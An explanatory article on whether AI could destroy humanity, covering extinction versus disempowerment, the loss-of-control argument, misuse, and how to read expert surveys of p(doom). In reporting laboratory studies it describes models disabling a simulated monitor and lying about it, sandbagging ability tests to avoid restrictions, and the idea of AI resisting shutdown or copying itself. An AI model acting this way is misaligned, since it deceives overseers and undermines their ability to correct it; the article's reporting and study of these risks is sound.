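# Could AI destroy humanity? What experts and the public think, and how researchers explain the risk to adults and children

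## What does it mean to say that AI could destroy humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming and scientific research. Some of the scientists who build it believe that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Others with the same training think that neither will happen. The worry is older than today's systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing.

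### Extinction and disempowerment

People who say that AI could destroy humanity can mean different outcomes, all covered by the term *existential risk*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, as a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided such risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. Another is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In arguments about AI, the term mostly refers to either human extinction or *disempowerment*, in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing the two because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

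Extinction means that no human being remains alive. If a disease designed with an AI system's help killed nine people in ten, it would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction. About 800 million people would still be alive, many of them in places that depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction would have to explain what kills the survivors.

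Humanity could be disempowered without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI systems do nearly all the paid work, because they do it better and more cheaply, while people live comfortably on investments or state payments. The state gets its revenue by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, so officials have little reason to heed those citizens, and more and more of the economy serves purposes that no person chose. Population and income could both be at record highs. People delegate decisions all the time, to machines and to each other, and the loss of control becomes an existential catastrophe only once they have no realistic way of taking those decisions back.

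Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer meet their basic needs, and that this process could plausibly end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for what they leave out and calls their forecasts rather unlikely.

The term *p(doom)*, an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is ambiguous in the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore disagree about how likely extinction is. A question that covers any of these outcomes should draw an answer at least as high as a question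 about extinction alone.

### The argument in four steps

Experts mostly fear that people could cause a catastrophe by losing control of a very powerful AI system or by using one as a weapon. The argument about losing control is less intuitive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets it out in six premises, and a shorter version has four steps.

1. *AI systems become more capable than people.* In many versions the end point is *superintelligence*, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view among people working on AI safety that it will arrive soon, once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. Carlsmith's argument needs less than that: systems that outdo the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research,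 strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would get them.

2. *Their goals are not reliably the intended ones.* Developers train a system on examples and feedback, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. When it ends up pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, researchers speak of *misalignment*. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

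3. *They resist correction.* Almost any goal is harder to reach for a system that someone has switched off, and easier for one with money, computers and influence. A capable planner might therefore hide what it is doing or block a shutdown, simply as a means to its end. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

4. *People cannot stop them.* This is *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. If such systems then put the world to uses that leave no room for human needs, people die out or lose their say for good.

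Carlsmith makes each of his premises conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can multiply their probabilities. Someone who gave each of the four steps above an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would estimate the overall probability at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% per step, the result is about 6%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about single steps can therefore produce very different final estimates.

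Researchers have observed only parts of steps 2 and 3, and only in laboratories. When experimenters told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. But these situations were staged, and the models typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. They add that people also have to give a system the opportunity to do so, by connecting it to power grids, bank accounts or large amounts of computing, a condition that the four steps leave out.

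Sceptics usually reject the jump in step 3 from imperfect goals to a bid for power over everyone. Thorstad (2026) makes the most careful version of this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He grants that power would help with a wide range of goals. But he notes that money would help with most of his own goals too, and it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and Thorstad finds no good defence of that claim. The known cases of misalignment are small and often involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing the tomatoes it had failed to water.

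Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than the bank example because it shows only that a model can give the right answer. The worry is about what a more capable system would do when it had something to gain, and models now regularly detect when someone is testing them. His logical point does not depend on this example, though. The usefulness of power does not by itself prove that a system would take it regardless of the consequences.

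Other sceptics reject different steps in the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with common objections. 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and 42% that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. The last objection is only about timing, and it becomes weaker as systems improve. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other researchers question how quickly AI's abilities will turn into influence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect this to happen only as fast as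 people and organisations change. Two of them had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), against treating AI as something like a separate species.

### The route through misuse

Those objections don't apply to the other route, *misuse*, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example to make a weapon. The system does what its user asks, so steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary, and someone who is certain that AI will never have goals of its own can still fear misuse. The argument depends on a person or group willing to cause mass death, an AI system able to supply skills they lack, and safeguards that fail.

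Biological weapons are the usual example of misuse. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is a reason to take the danger of an attack seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for a risk of extinction, since an attack that killed millions, or even billions, of people would still leave survivors. Misuse could also lead to disempowerment if a small group used AI to seize power and could never be removed.

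### From specialist papers to one sentence

Before 2015, few people outside a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists discussed whether AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom's 2002 paper gave them a vocabulary. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The wider public heard about the risk mainly after the chatbot ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, coordinated an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments".

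Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The trade publication CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatures at its release. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the companies building the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

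The main objection to the sentence is that it names no mechanism. Someone who feared terrorists with AI-designed germs could sign it, as could someone who feared uncontrollable machines or someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand. The Center deliberately kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and to show how many shared it. The statement is strong evidence that many experts are concerned, but it is almost worthless as evidence of how large the risk is. The press release blurred this difference by putting the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline, although the signatories had compared priorities, not probabilities. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed disempowerment among the "immediate AI risks", separate from any threat to human existence, so even the organisers did not use "disempowerment" in the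 sense given above.

Sinha (2026) estimates in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public discussion at least once a year since the pause letter, most recently in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning.

### How to read a survey

Researchers use surveys to measure how many experts are worried and how worried they are, which a list of signatures cannot show. The results depend heavily on whom they ask and how they summarise the answers.

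Suppose ten researchers each give a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Nine say 1% and one says 90%. The *mean*, or average, is (9 × 1% + 90%) ÷ 10 = 9.9%. The *median*, the middle value when the answers are put in order, is 1%. A journalist could truthfully report either figure, though nobody in the group gave an answer close to 10%. The median matches the typical answer but gives no sign that one researcher is far more worried than the rest. The mean does reflect that researcher's answer, which alone raises it by almost nine percentage points. When a mean is far above the median, a minority has given very high answers, and it helps to check how many people that is.

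Survey results also depend on who answers. In a *random sample*, researchers choose people by chance from the whole group they want to describe, so a thousand respondents can represent a country. Many surveys of experts rely on *volunteers* instead. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and most of the AI safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme. A low response rate can distort the results if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 experts are worried, and 20% of the worried experts reply but only 10% of the others do. The survey would receive 60 worried replies and 70 others, so 46% of respondents would be worried, compared with 30% of all the experts. Emailing ten times as many people with the same response rates would produce the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error.

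The *margin of error* that pollsters publish measures how far a random sample is likely to differ from the whole population by chance. For a result near 50%, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 10 points for 100. If 52% of 1,000 randomly chosen adults agree with a statement, the share in the whole population is probably between 49% and 55%, and a second poll that finds 50% does not show that opinion has changed. Even if Field's 111 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin would be about 9 points. The margin of error does not include errors that arise because some people never replied or because respondents understood a question in different ways.

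## What chance of extinction do AI researchers give when surveyed?

In October 2023, in the largest survey to collect probabilities from AI researchers, at least half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The average answer was 16.2%. Other groups have given typical answers from 2% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who was surveyed and how the question was worded.

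### Polls from before ChatGPT

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom mention this poll as a forerunner of their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013.

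The survey went to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, giving the worst, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", an average of 18%.

The average estimate varied widely among the four groups. It was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 29 of the world's 100 most-cited AI authors who replied, and 6% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and people who attended them supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The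 other two groups together averaged about 7%.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, reduced this problem by inviting people who had published at the field's top conferences, whatever they thought about the future. In 2016, 352 of them replied, giving a median probability of 5% that the long-run impact of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another team asked the same kind of researchers a similar question in 2019, and the median among 524 respondents was 2%.

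AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, writing to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the median was again 5%. This time, some respondents also directly estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median was 5% among 149 people who saw a general version of the question, and 10% among 162 people who saw a version about losing control of AI systems. Those 162 responses are probably the source of a much-repeated claim from that period that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

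### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the team expanded the survey the following year. The researchers collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. In all, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

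Nearly every respondent gave two answers about catastrophe. For one, they assumed that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five outcomes, much as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. For the other, they each saw one of three wordings, chosen at random. In the basic wording, they estimated the probability that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second wording specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third added a time limit to the basic wording, "within the next 100 years".

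| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

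The means were higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a mean of 16.2% for the basic wording. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year version, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome.

None of these questions was about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents commented on other kinds of catastrophe. The researchers' median for extinction alone should therefore be no higher than the medians in the table, and could be much lower.

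Press reports mostly missed this distinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer of a divided group as a collective forecast and left out disempowerment, which the question also covered. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* kept the full wording but called the 5% a mean, when the mean was more than three times as high.

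The medians in the table are all either 5% or 10%, probably because people like to answer in round numbers. For the basic wording, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. That is just under half, so the median fell to the next most popular answer, 5%. For the loss-of-control version, the share was 51%, so the median was 10%. The median doubled because of a difference of four percentage points, which chance alone could produce with samples of this size.

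The same difference between the two medians appeared in 2022, so the wording may also have had some effect. If it did, the researchers as a group were inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all of them together.

There is a clearer inconsistency between each person's two answers. On average, respondents gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes of every kind, but about 15% to extinction or disempowerment, which most people would count as extremely bad. The 9% answer assumed that very capable machines will exist, which should, if anything, have raised it. Respondents probably kept it low because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of which were not catastrophic. This is a *wording effect*, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put, and it is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages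 as precise.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Answers must fall between 0% and 100%, so when the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it. High answers therefore raise the mean much more than low answers can lower it.

Suppose the 53% of respondents who gave less than 10% to the basic question averaged 3%. The other 47% must then have averaged about 31% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. A handful of people answering 100% could not have raised the mean this much. Even if the rest of the 47% had all answered exactly 10%, about one in nine of all respondents would have had to answer 100%.

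The median also does not show some changes of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023 the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. More than half of those asked about other people's fears of future AI attributed them "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety.

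Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance". The argument for loss of control depends heavily on that trait, so a typical respondent may have had misuse or another route to extinction in mind, or may have considered power-seeking unlikely but possible.

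### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. One reader of Grace's (2024) summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many AI researchers were not very concerned about the risks and might never have opened the survey. If so, the published figures would be too high.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the effect was large. Most people invited could not tell from the invitation that the survey would include questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because those questions annoyed them. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried of all, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

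Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts looked separately at those who had thought about this "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

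This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about people at the other extreme, who find the subject silly and delete any email about the future of AI. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, too few to settle anything, and two of them mentioned disapproval of what such research might lead to.

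The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general. This fits the view of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who had ignored her own invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suspected that junior people with less email would be more likely to respond. But seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes, so more replies from senior researchers would probably not have changed the result much.

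Mitchell's other complaint, that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to answer. Many researchers at those conferences study harms that AI already causes. The 5% figure comes from people who publish at large technical conferences, so it can't tell us what the ethics researchers would have said.

### Did the questions exaggerate the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, because not every AI researcher accepts that they will. His complaint is fair for the question on long-run impact, but it does not apply to the three questions about extinction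 or disempowerment, since respondents who thought such machines were impossible could answer 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it was supposed to happen, what the AI could do or when. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 has the same weakness. However, the loss-of-control version of the question names a general cause, and people who saw it gave answers at least as high as those who saw the basic version, so there is no sign that vagueness alone raised the estimates.

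Other critics object that AI Impacts paid for the survey with grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has backed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to see AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied in Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that much of the money went to the respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it for the funders' sake.

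Funding is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the answers. An organisation with other interests might not have included three versions of a question about extinction. But the team published its questions and anonymised data, so anyone who suspects that the wording influenced the answers can test a different wording.

People may also write "5%" when they mean something much smaller. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5%. The many answers of 10%, 20% or more would also need explaining.

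That reply counts against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind. It counts less strongly against the possibility that they had no number in mind and used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. The median was the same among people who had barely thought about the subject, which supports his view. This finding rules out one bias in the survey, but it also means that many of the answers were quick guesses.

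Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are not reliable forecasters. The forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace defends publishing the numbers on the more modest ground that the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

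I can't find support in the critics' arguments for the headline claim that the survey *exaggerated* the risk.

They show that the figure is rough and that it measures opinion about a loosely defined group of outcomes, but none of them shows that a better survey would produce a lower number.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the practice of collecting probabilities. They argue that it treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of describing a risk. In the summer of 2024 the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

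Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or equalled the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

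The analysed responses amount to about 4% of the people contacted, a much lower rate than in the AI Impacts survey, so the doubts about who replied are stronger here. But the two results do not contradict each other. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud that is already under way. In the 2023 survey, too, the scenario that most respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern was the spread of false information, at 86%. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction is not at the front of most researchers' minds, but their 3% figure does not measure how many consider it possible.

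### Who gets the question

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Among these, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's answer in 2023.

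The leaders gave these higher answers even though their question had a deadline, which should lower the probability. Selection must be part of the reason, because people who consider a danger negligible rarely spend their careers on it and are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. Some people in the field also complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought within AI safety.

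Selection alone could produce a difference of this size. On the rough estimate above, the 47% of researchers who answered the basic question with at least 10% in 2023 gave an average of about 31%. A summit of only such researchers would have had a mean close to 34%, even if they knew no more than their colleagues.

Other self-selected groups show the same pattern:

- Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people who volunteered around the end of 2024 to predict the next year's progress in AI. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.
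- At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the basic one of 2023. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* records.

Another possible explanation is that people who study the subject find good reasons to worry. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the danger makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. Separating the two would require following the same researchers over several years, rather than surveying them once.

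News reports that "experts say 5%" and that "experts say 25%" can both be accurate, because they describe different groups of experts. Neither group is neutral. The safety leaders have thought about the question far more than most AI researchers, but nearly all of them had already decided that it mattered.

### How old the numbers are

The 2023 survey is still the standard reference for what AI researchers believe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes how researchers asked 241 AI models the basic question and compared the results with the 1,321 human answers from October 2023. More recent surveys include another round that AI Impacts ran in 2024 and summed up in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

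Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can support that policy for reasons other than extinction. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% preferred a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The difference between the surveys may not reflect a large change of mind, because the questions were different and the respondents may not have been comparable.

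No large survey fielded in 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a new estimate from AI researchers of the probability of extinction or disempowerment, so the main figure predates three years of rapid progress. Researchers' estimates have not necessarily risen since. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

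## Why do experts disagree so widely, and what are their numbers worth?

Well-known figures in AI have put the risk of catastrophe at everything from below 1% to 99.99%. Some of that spread comes from people predicting different outcomes by different dates. But even when researchers gave 22 people the same definition and deadline, the median estimate in one half of the group was more than 150 times as high as in the other half. Eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

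### Estimates of different things

Several of the best-known personal estimates appear in Axios and in Field. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), by a panel of five Australian academics including Snoswell and Shafiabady, gives the time frame for Hinton's estimate.

| Who | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99%, elsewhere 99.99% | 2024 (for the 99%) | Existential catastrophe | None given |
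| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | None given | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI | About 20% | None given | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Reported October 2025 | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 1% | 2023 | "Doom", undefined | None given |

Hinton and Amodei may disagree about the risk of extinction, even though they seem to agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can recover. If Amodei meant it that way, his estimate for extinction could be far lower than Hinton's.

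Estimates also cover different periods. Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years is a risk of roughly 0.35–0.74% a year, if the risk stays constant. At that rate, the risk over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100 would be 23–43%. Comparing his 10–20% directly with someone else's estimate for 2100 therefore understates how worried he is.

Most people who give these figures also don't say what they expect everyone else to do. Two people could both say 5% but want opposite policies, because one thinks AI is fairly harmless and the other thinks it is very dangerous but that governments will probably step in.

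Hinton doesn't claim that his own figure is reliable. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, adding that such people are reporting a gut feeling. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he is confident that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### Four months of argument

To get estimates based on more than gut feeling, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters happening by fixed dates. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away.

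According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The AI experts disagreed more among themselves than the two groups disagreed with each other. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Those two figures differ by a factor of almost 50, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight. Knowing that someone is an AI expert is therefore little help in predicting what number they will give.

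Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Even so, few people changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the disagreement puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, since each side should have learned from the other's best arguments. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

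Only the second of those findings is good evidence for the theory. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous once it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later. The theory also has to explain why the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning, and that his teammates were "mostly anonymous usernames". Another found comment threads a poor place to discuss anything so complicated. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also an unusual group, as 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

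### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the Institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

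Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to AI, which would have counted in the AI Impacts surveys.

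The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the concerned group's small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

The organisers tested several explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence that the two sides had not misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

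They also asked both sides to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so the evidence of the next few years probably won't end the argument.

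Both sides thought very capable AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

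These judgements came from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the way many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Both starting points are reasonable, and no experiment before 2100 is likely to show which one applies to AI.

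When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the death of half the population or a severe drop in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, up from 20% and 0.12%. The question had both a later deadline and a broader list of disasters, so it is hard to say which change narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

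Field's simpler explanation is that many AI experts don't worry because they have never studied the case for worrying. Of the 111 he surveyed, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power. A third knew as little about the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms. Among respondents familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

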